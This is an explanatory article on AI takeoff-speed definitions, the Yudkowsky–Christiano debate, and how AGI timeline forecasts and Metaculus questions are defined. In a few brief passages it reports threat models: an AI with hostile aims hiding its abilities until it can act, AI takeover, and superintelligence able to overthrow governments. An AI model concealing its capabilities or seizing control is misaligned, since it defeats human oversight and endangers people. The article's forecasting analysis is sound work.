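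AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the rule to estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC, checking whether the economy had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling within four times that number. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years, and another case probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be the first such event in about five thousand years, although the oldest figures are sparse and rely heavily on guesswork.

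Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on that analysis, later argued against defining takeoff by economic growth at all, because AI might take control of the future from humans well before or well after growth accelerated.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that a steady rise in AI can also fail the test for a slow takeoff. Suppose AI produces 2 per cent of world output and its contribution grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. Total output rises by 21 per cent in the first year and by about 150 per cent in the second, so it more than doubles in one year without first doubling over four. The takeoff counts as fast even though AI's own growth rate never changed, because AI was at first too small a part of the economy for its growth to raise total output much.

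The output statistics that Christiano's rule depends on can also change little after a large technical advance. Statisticians measure real output by adjusting for the price of a basket of goods. If AI makes half of a fixed basket ten times cheaper and leaves the other half alone, the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If it makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the same money still buys only twice as much.

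### One decade under several definitions

Matthew Barnett collected the competing meanings in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), after finding that people who argued for "fast" or "slow" takeoff often meant something quite different from what he had assumed. His list includes FOOM, Hanson's view, Bostrom's three durations and Christiano's rule, along with several that use other measures:

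- In a continuous takeoff, powerful AI arrives roughly when one would have expected by extrapolating past progress. Barnett adapted this from Grace, who measured the size of a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress it would have taken to get the same improvement.
- Tobias Baumann defined a soft takeoff by how quickly autonomous AI's share of world economic activity rises. He suggested that one might count this in "economic time" or "political time", which adjust for how fast the economy or society is changing, as well as in calendar years.
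- Eric Drexler expected many specialised AI services and no single general system. Improvement would be recursive because the services would help to develop one another, with no need for any of them to rewrite itself.
- "No takeoff" was Barnett's own term for the belief that AI will never push economic growth to a very high rate, perhaps 30 per cent in a year.

In an imaginary decade, world output grows by 3 per cent a year until the end of 2030, by 19 per cent a year from 2031 to 2034, and by 100 per cent in 2035. Developers build human-level AI in 2033 and superintelligence about a year later, in 2034.

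| Definition | What decides the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki's hard and soft | Time from human level to superintelligence, and locality | On the border between months and years |
| Bostrom's fast, moderate and slow | Time from human level to superintelligence | Moderate |
| Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Growth of world output | Slow |
| FOOM | Whether one system outgrows all others | Unknown, since the figures cover the whole world |
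| Continuous takeoff | Whether progress follows earlier trends | A break for output, unknown for AI itself |
| Baumann's soft takeoff | How quickly AI's share of the economy rises | Unknown |
| No takeoff | Whether growth ever becomes very high | Wrong, since output doubles in 2035 |

An ordinary reader would call this extremely fast, because output quadruples in five years instead of the 47 or so it would take at 3 per cent annual growth. If told to expect a "slow takeoff", that reader would be badly unprepared, even though the term is correct by Christiano's definition.

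A small change in growth would also reverse the "slow" classification. If output had grown by 18 per cent a year instead of 19, it would have risen by only 94 per cent from 2031 to 2034, and the decade would count as fast. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one, and the example narrowly fails this test. Output more than doubles over 2034 and 2035, but it grew by only 95 per cent over the previous eight years. The rule's exact thresholds make it possible to settle a bet, but takeoffs on either side of a threshold can be almost identical.

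### Speed, continuity and locality

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff in a chat room after Yudkowsky wrote a hostile commentary on Christiano's post. They spent much of the conversation working out where they disagreed. The argument covered how long takeoff lasts, whether progress is smooth from one system to the next, and whether one project gets far ahead of everyone else.

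Christiano's main claim was that progress would be continuous. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, until AI made AI research twice as productive. The next doubling might take another six months and the one after that three months. This is close to the series of shrinking intervals that Yudkowsky had used on the Extropians list in the 1990s, and progress eventually becomes very fast. Christiano argued that if some system could FOOM in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have got there first.

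Yudkowsky answered that a continuous process can still produce abrupt results, and returned to his comparison with a nuclear pile. He accepted that an AI mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it, but thought the interval might be a month or an hour. This is a strong reply to any argument that relies on continuity alone, because a weaker system could come first without coming much earlier. Christiano therefore needed separate reasons to think the gap would be years.

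Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. Progress is perfectly regular on the right graph, but nobody has that graph in advance, so people outside the field see almost no progress until the sudden transformation.

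Yudkowsky's main historical example was again the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so easy improvements remained to be found. AI companies, he argued, try hard to make their systems useful and would find such improvements early. Alexander thought this answer weakened the comparison. Yudkowsky still took the human case as proof that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for.

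They also disagreed about whether economic output was worth measuring. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5 per cent until an AI killed everyone. He thought regulators would keep most early uses of AI off the market, so a company might be able to build a true self-driving car, and to destroy the world, before it got permission to sell the car. As Alexander explains, an AI with hostile aims might also hide its abilities until it could act on those aims. There would then be no four-year doubling, even if the technology had improved smoothly for decades.

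Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement about investment raised the question of locality, or whether one group could make the decisive advance alone. Christiano expected companies to put trillions of dollars into AI before the decisive stage, leaving few cheap and important discoveries for one group to make by itself. He attributed jumps such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, to a large laboratory entering a field where single programmers had done much of the work. Yudkowsky thought the decisive system could be an odd prototype at the edge of the field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane had been. In his view, heavy spending on AI in general would not help competitors if most of it went in a slightly different direction.

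The three properties therefore need separate evidence. If a laboratory secretly improved its AI in small, regular steps, progress would be continuous and local. If a published discovery brought a sudden jump that every large company copied within weeks, progress would be discontinuous but not very local. Either could happen quickly or slowly.

Much of the practical advice assumes that the properties occur together. In Alexander's account, a slow takeoff gives people warning, lets them experiment on weaker systems, and leaves the outcome to many governments and companies, so policy work matters most. A fast takeoff gives little warning and puts whoever has the first AI in control, so researchers must solve the technical problems beforehand. But if a takeoff were smooth and spread over many companies, yet finished in eighteen months, there would be little time for policy work and no single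 developer to advise.

Christiano, the best-known advocate of the slow view, still put about a one-third chance on a fast takeoff, according to Alexander. He and Yudkowsky later bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander admitted that he hadn't worked out how the bet related to the rest of the argument.

### The quarrel over the word "slow"

Christiano had noticed that his "slow" takeoff brings large effects sooner, because weaker AI systems transform the economy before the most powerful ones exist. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. The effects come sooner relative to the date of superintelligence, but people who expected slow takeoffs usually also expected superintelligence to arrive later.

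When the post came out in 2018, one reader complained that "slow takeoff" made him think of human-level robots walking around for decades while society adjusted. Christiano thought policymakers would have some time to understand what was happening, but it would all take place within a few years and people could easily fail to respond. Bostrom's slow takeoff allowed decades for institutions to adapt. Because both used the same term, readers can easily make the mistake of thinking Christiano's forecast allows that much time too.

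In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), the LessWrong contributor Raemon argued for dropping the term "slow takeoff". He had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time. He now thought a smooth takeoff might well finish sooner than a sharp one, because developers would use AI to build better AI throughout rather than only near the end. He argued that policymakers new to the subject would hear "slow" and think they had more time. By then OpenAI had put a slower takeoff into its public strategy, so the term was no longer confined to specialists.

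Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp", and would also have accepted "soft" and "hard". He considered "continuous" and "discontinuous" accurate but too long for people to use. A poll under the post also included "long duration" and "short duration", "gradual", "steep" and "shallow", "predictable" and "unpredictable", and "hare" and "tortoise".

All of these were criticized. One commenter cared most about the time between the first AI able to transform the economy and the first far beyond humans, and pointed out that this could be short even if progress was smooth. For example, training the earlier system might take 3 × 10^33 computing operations and training the later one 10^34. A company quickly expanding its computing power could get from one to the other in a year without a sudden jump. "Long" and "short" would describe this interval better than "slow" and "fast", but they sound too much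 like long and short timelines.

Other commenters thought that "smooth" and "gradual" were just as soothing as "slow". To someone outside the industry, a smooth takeoff lasting a year would still be a shock. Another proposal was to call takeoffs "concentrated" or "distributed", because people explaining why speed matters often end up talking about who gains power. Those terms would bring back the idea of locality but leave out duration.

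One commenter defended the old words, arguing that people have no trouble understanding that a train can be faster than a car and still arrive later if it leaves later. Raemon replied that in a conversation about when AI will arrive, "fast" naturally means "soon", and the commenter largely accepted this.

The most persuasive objection applied to all pairs of opposites, not only "fast" and "slow". One participant noted that some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years and others if it lasts more than six months, and that they also disagree about when it starts and ends. He preferred to name two events and estimate the time between them. He cared most about the time between senior officials realising what is coming and the arrival of the first AIs that could take over the world. Another commenter used three numbers, for the years until AI transforms the economy, then until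 it fully matches humans, and then until it surpasses them. His own were 1.5, 1 and 0.5, while a friend's were 4, 2 and 0.1. The friend expected the first two stages to take longer and the last to be shorter, a difference that a single label of "fast" or "slow" would hide.

Nobody in the discussion named a policymaker who had misread the term. One commenter was willing to bet that no American president would use "slow takeoff" in a speech about AI. Raemon was worried instead about an adviser reading a report by someone who was already confused. That is plausible, but it would be hard to detect.

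### Short timelines and different takeoffs

In February 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argued in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that takeoff speed had become the main hidden disagreement. Ten years earlier, people had argued about whether AGI was a century away or perhaps only twenty years. By 2026, even many who were not especially worried about extinction expected something they called AGI within five or ten years. Cotra (2026) suspected that these people still thought AI was very far from transforming the physical world.

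Cotra wanted a measure that did not depend on anyone's definition of superintelligence, so she chose progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace over the past twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline pace the world will then see in each calendar year.

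People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will first spend some months improving its own software, with little visible change in physical technology. They expect the resulting superintelligence to then produce centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI also has to automate the factories and equipment its development depends on. They expect the acceleration to be more gradual and to show up earlier in the physical world, but still to take only a few years to get from automated science to a world nobody would recognise. The sceptics Cotra had in mind expect no takeoff. They think automated research might speed up progress modestly, or only keep it from slowing down.

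These differences affect decisions that governments might have to make soon. The first country to develop AGI could probably impose its will on the others if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons technology, but it could not if the weapons lead were only seven months. Cotra similarly argues that slowing AI down is more attractive if it gives people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrives.

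Her measure is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to add a year's progress in batteries to a year's progress in spacecraft. It also can't be applied to the imaginary decade above, because output figures don't show what people invented. But it would work tolerably well for the cases she cares about, because experts who couldn't tell 1.2 years of progress from 1.4 could easily tell either from a hundred years.

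Her account also shows how much a takeoff estimate depends on the definition of AGI. She noted that people who expected AGI within a year or two often had a milder version in mind. Measuring takeoff from a less capable system makes it longer, even if both sides agree on when the world will change. Some of the apparent disagreement about takeoff is therefore disagreement about what counts as AGI.

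Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, do not fit neatly into any of Cotra's three groups. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they call advanced AI a transformative technology. But they think slow human and organisational change will limit its effects more than any shortage of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They called such technologies "normal" while accepting that they transform society.

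The 2026 essay sorts opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. Kapoor and colleagues complain that many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take only the potential seriously. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask next whether trials could safely become faster, perhaps by running some tests on computers.

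On this view, if an AI became superintelligent within days but world output never doubled in a year, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition but not by Christiano's. Max More made much the same point in 1998, when he predicted a surge but no singularity.

In 2021 Yudkowsky, too, expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI from changing the economy much, and he concluded that there would be no warning in growth figures. He disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about whether a sufficiently capable AI would need anyone's permission. If it would, hospitals, courts and regulators limit how fast change can happen, but if it could act without them, their slowness would only keep the world looking normal for longer.

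## What "timelines" count down to

The measured length of a takeoff depends on which definition of AGI it starts from, and forecasts of when AI will arrive also depend on the definition used. In careful use, a *timeline* is not a single date but a probability distribution, which gives the chance that an event will have happened by each future year. The *median* is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Neither means much unless the forecaster names the event, and people who talk about their timelines often don't.

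### From "When Singularity?" to "AI timelines"

People predicted dates for thinking machines long before they called the predictions timelines. The wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* includes a 1965 prediction by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In January 2002, under the subject line "When Singularity?", Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he expected the singularity between 2005 and 2020, and more probably between 2008 and 2015. Another subscriber had just reminded him that a year earlier he had given 2008 to 2025. On Yudkowsky's SL4 list, Dani Eder wrote of "the dating of the singularity" in 2003, and an April 2004 thread was titled "AI timeframes".

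Yudkowsky's institute was using the word "timelines" by 2009, though the word may have appeared earlier. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented a web application that helped people think through "possible timelines for strong artificial intelligence". Users drew separate probability curves for how long computers would keep getting faster, how much computation it takes to model a brain, and whether a nuclear war would interrupt the work, and the program combined them. Many users found that the scenario they had thought most likely had less than half of their total probability. The paper also used "timelines" for the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions, which had no probabilities attached, so the word already had a looser sense.

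In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala made "timeline predictions" a category of AI forecast. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI timeline predictions* noticed that people are more likely to talk publicly about AI timelines if they think the timelines are short. Around 2015 the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, published a report on "HLMI timelines", using a common abbreviation for human-level or high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* also treated an AI timeline as a claim about when human-level AI would exist. Leaving the milestone unstated did little harm as long as nearly everyone had human-level AI in mind.

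"Short timelines" had meanwhile become the name of a position. *Thoughts on short timelines*, a 2018 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, used it for the belief that AGI might come within about ten years. That year the LessWrong post *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)* described ten to twenty years as short enough that readers might want to change what they were doing. By 2022 people were using such labels for each other. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) wrote that he had offered bets to people with short timelines and that others now saw him as "a long AI timelines guy". He wrote the post because he had changed his mind and the label no longer fitted.

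Describing a person's timelines as "short" or "long" works badly when they have different expectations for different milestones. Commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster compared his views with those of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the update. He expected AI to take over coding a little sooner than Lifland did, and to surpass top experts at everything a little later.

### The event at the end

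In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, listed six things that people time:

1. the development of an AI system with particular capabilities;
2. some effect on the physical world;
3. the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer in practice change the outcome;
4. AI taking over AI research, with humans out of the loop;
5. a visible takeover, with AIs clearly in charge;
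6. the death of everyone.

These could be years apart, and several might never happen. A forecaster can give a median year only for an event they think is at least 50 per cent likely to ever happen. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 30 per cent has no median date for it, even if they think any takeover would come within three years. Mowshowitz also expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, so they might disagree even afterwards about when the point of no return had passed.

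The Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project have published unusually exact milestones. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes its panel as a three-year survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with very good records at predicting world events). The panel's AGI question appears in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, defined its coding milestone in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and its research milestone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

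| Milestone | What has to happen | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | AI can do roughly what people can; the details vary | AI Impacts |
| Transformative AI | AI brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, in 2016 |
| AGI | A commercial AI system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Forecasting Research Institute |
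| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Lifland and colleagues |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues |
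| Superintelligence | AI can do approximately everything better than people | Mowshowitz |
| Point of no return | Human decisions can no longer change the outcome | Mowshowitz |

The wording of a milestone can also obscure whether it refers to what AI could do or what it is doing. A 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten gave AGI a 25 per cent chance by 2027, defining it as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. A reader who wanted to bet against this proposed counting the jobs AI had actually taken over. As the reader understood it, the post's central scenario put almost ten years between AGI and AI doing half of all knowledge work. The post and the reader could therefore both be right about AGI in 2027, with very little change in employment that year.

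### What a panel's median means

The simplest way to produce a timeline is to ask many people and report the median answer. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI, as defined in the table, exists. It also asked them what year this would happen, assuming it did. The median answers were 80 per cent and 2050 among experts, and 80 per cent and 2047 among superforecasters.

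The experts gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, assuming it comes this century. Multiplying by 0.8 turns these into overall chances of roughly 20, 40 and 60 per cent, so the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not is later than 2050, somewhere before 2065. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

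The panel's other answers show how much the date depends on the milestone. The same experts gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Superforecasters gave the same odds for 2028. Both groups thus expected about twenty years to pass between an AI that reliably does a programmer's day of work and one that outperforms strong professionals in every desk job. A footnote to the announcement describes the AGI milestone differently, as AI that outperforms the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, so a reader who relied on the footnote would apply the 2050 date to the wrong milestone.

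### From a story to a model

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known forecast. It is a story that describes, month by month, how an imaginary company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems go from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. They called this roughly their median guess, but thought it might plausibly go about five times faster or slower, so a change that takes a year in the story could take about ten weeks or five years.

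The year in the title was Kokotajlo's *mode* for the intelligence explosion, the single most likely year, rather than the group's median. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while they were working on it. They kept 2027 because it was still his mode and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 25 per cent chance and each of the next few years 15 per cent, the mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50 per cent.

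A detailed story is useful because people can check it as time passes. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. At that rate, going from full coding automation to superintelligence would take from late 2027 to mid-2029. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

For its later forecasts the group used a mathematical model. Lifland and colleagues described a simplified version in August 2026, based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity they extrapolate is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, and the wait is

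5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

which leads from August 2026 to May 2028.

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months, so the starting point matters more. The evidence for present uplift included a survey of Anthropic's staff, whose average estimate was 4, and an experiment by the testing organisation METR that found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low. With the same doubling time, starting at 4 brings the Automated Coder forward to September 2027, and starting at 1.2 delays it to May 2029. Forecasters who agree on the definition and the trend can differ by twenty months because they disagree about how useful AI is today.

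The full model also allowed for AI speeding up research, and had two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, although the group admitted in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they might have unconsciously biased the inputs towards their existing views. The agreement is weak evidence because the same people supplied the guesses for every method.

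Each author then adjusted the model's answer by judgement. Kokotajlo moved it a month earlier. Lifland moved it later to allow for shortages of training data and unnoticed mistakes. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60. Their final medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it wouldn't arrive before October 2070.

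In November, METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to revise all their forecasts. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by then. They kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, and in those the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This adjustment repairs a model that had just failed and is not fresh evidence for it. But several simpler extrapolations, most of which ignored any further acceleration, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They all concluded that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

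### Comparing forecasts from November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, wrote that month in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he expected AIs to be as good as the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected superintelligence, by which he meant AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field, to follow by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

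Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also gave two forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a roughly 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for "full automation" was 2040.

Patel's date of 2030 was for an ability, while Erdil's 2040 was for the automation of work, which could come years later. If AI matched the best experts in every field in 2030 and employers took another decade to hand over all the work, both dates would be right. Erdil's 20 per cent is much easier to compare with the figure from Kokotajlo, who took part in the same conversation and gave more than 50 per cent for the same event by the same date. Both men thought the difference was not huge and that either figure called for a serious plan.

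Comparing milestones can also widen a disagreement. Patel's superintelligence is close to TED-AI, which the AI Futures Project labels "AGI" in its graphs. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals. Patel therefore expected the higher level of ability about twenty years before the panel's median expert expected the lower one. Some of the gap comes from the panel's other conditions, since an expensive system that a company kept to itself would not count as AGI. Some may come from timing, because the panel answered in the spring, before the evidence that changed Patel's mind. These differences probably don't account for all twenty years.

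The forecasts also differ in what they assume about policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano saw a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down. Mowshowitz himself thought the Superhuman AI Researcher somewhat less than 50 per cent likely in 2027. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had done anything to slow progress. If governments or companies do slow progress, a late arrival will not disprove forecasts that assumed they wouldn't.

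### How short is "short"?

In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, described how the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines had changed. She recalled that before ChatGPT came out in 2022, people with "short timelines" argued for a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps ten or twenty years, while their opponents saw no evidence that it would come within thirty. In 2016 Karnofsky took 8,500 words to defend a more than 10 per cent chance of it by 2036. By 2025 even well-known sceptics were giving dates within twenty years, and people called those timelines long. Toner preferred the vague term "human-level AI" to "AGI" because it prompts listeners to ask "human-level at what?"

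One reader replied that long timelines had become short only in tech circles. Two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them. The 2026 panel partly supports the objection, because 2050 was still 24 years away.

The meaning of "short" has also changed, though less visibly. In 2016 a person could have short timelines by giving a modest probability to an early date, even if they thought a much later date more likely. In 2026 people usually apply the word to the median estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, who gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, has short timelines by the older standard and very long ones by the newer.

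Some of the movement since 2016 certainly reflects a change in what people expect. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 with the definition unchanged. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and the heads of AI companies were the only group to overestimate it, though only slightly. This is good evidence that many people had reason to bring their dates forward, but being right about eighteen months of progress doesn't show that someone is right about 2040.

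Other dates moved because the forecasters changed what they were forecasting. In 2025 Lifland was forecasting a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder that replaced it, so the new date would be a little earlier even if he had learned nothing new about AI. In August 2026 the group also decided that all its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Some members had already been assuming this, but the change would move the dates earlier for anyone who had been allowing for government delays.

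The two kinds of change are often hard to separate. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gave Erdil's earlier median for the full automation of *remote work* as 2045. His newer date, 2040, is for "full automation". If that phrase includes physical work, he has shortened his timeline by more than the five years between the two dates. FutureSearch charted how several forecasters' dates moved through 2025 and early 2026 under a single definition of AGI, but conceded that the definition was "a bit of a stretch" for some of them.

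A forecast date can also stay the same while the question behind it changes. In a 2011 survey at an AGI conference, recorded by AI Impacts, the median participant gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. Fifteen years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts also answered 2050, but they were a different group, the AI they were asked about was defined much more precisely, and their answer assumed it would arrive before 2100.

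## Forecasting platforms turn the terms into questions

Nobody can score a forecast of "AGI" until somebody has defined it, and forecasting platforms require that definition in advance. Each question has a title, resolution criteria (the rules for settling it), a closing date and a running aggregate of forecasts. Most readers see only the title and the aggregate, but the criteria determine what people are forecasting.

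On Metaculus, anyone can submit a forecast, and the site scores forecasters for accuracy. According to AI Impacts, it combines their forecasts using a model that gives some people more weight than others. On Manifold, people bet with a play currency called Mana, and the market price of an answer serves as its probability.

### The tests for general AI

The best-known Metaculus question on the subject is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its background text, preserved in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), describes the field's goal as a machine that can do the same general-purpose reasoning as people. The criteria reduce this goal to four tests. Seven months later, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) left out "weakly" and set four harder tests.

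| Area | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90 per cent on a Winograd test, which checks whether a reader understands what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Average 90 per cent on a large set of exam-style questions in many subjects |
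| Mathematics and coding | Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Solve 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with a single answer to each |
| Games and manual work | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

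In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In an adversarial one, the judge asks questions designed to expose the machine. Both Metaculus questions require one unified system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem, so developers can't just combine four specialised programs. A public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers can settle either question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can vote on it.

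None of the eight tests involves holding a job or making a scientific discovery. According to the criteria, a typical college-educated person could easily pass all four of the weaker ones, so an AI could pass them and still be unable to run a business. But the general AI question also requires physical skill, which AGI usually doesn't. An AI that could do all desk work would fail if it could not build the model car.

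In February 2021 the median forecast for weakly general AI was 2036. By July 2025 it was May 2027, and by June 2026 it had moved back to June 2028. A few months later Metaculus showed 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the forecast between September 2026 and November 2029.

Metaculus's median date for general AI moved from 4 April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 that October, and was back to 15 April 2030 late in 2026. At some point the test also became slightly easier. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the Metaculus question, preserves an earlier version that required an average of 90 per cent on the exam-style set and at least 75 per cent in every subject. By March 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, only the 90 per cent average remained.

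Metaculus also changed the SAT requirement. The original wording allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the AI's training data, which would be very hard to verify for a model trained on much of the internet. Later versions omit this limit.

### How one test can move the date by years

One system has to pass all four tests, so the forecast depends on the hardest one remaining. Blockchain News reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, counted three of the four tests for weak AGI as met, with only the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge left. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an OpenAI agent that can use a computer, likewise calls the question "resolved in spirit" but still open because of that game. In the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because of the game and the requirement for a unified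 system.

Suppose a forecaster is certain that existing AI could pass all four tests, and is only waiting for somebody to run the Atari test and publish the result. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of that each year, her median forecast is one year away. If she lowers the chance to 20 per cent because researchers have lost interest in old video games, her median moves to just over three years away, even though her opinion of AI hasn't changed.

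Whether AI has met the other three tests depends on what "Loebner Silver Prize" means. The Loebner Prize was a Turing test competition last held in 2019, by then without judges. The LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the earlier format. The final had four rounds, and in each round each of the four judges questioned a bot and a person for 25 minutes. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post points out that even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance. If the four judges can only guess, at least two will choose wrongly 11 times out of 16, so a perfect bot would fail nearly a third of the time. That makes it hard to see how any system could pass the test "reliably".

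Metaculus opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* in 2021, two years after the last contest, and eventually resolved it as ambiguous.

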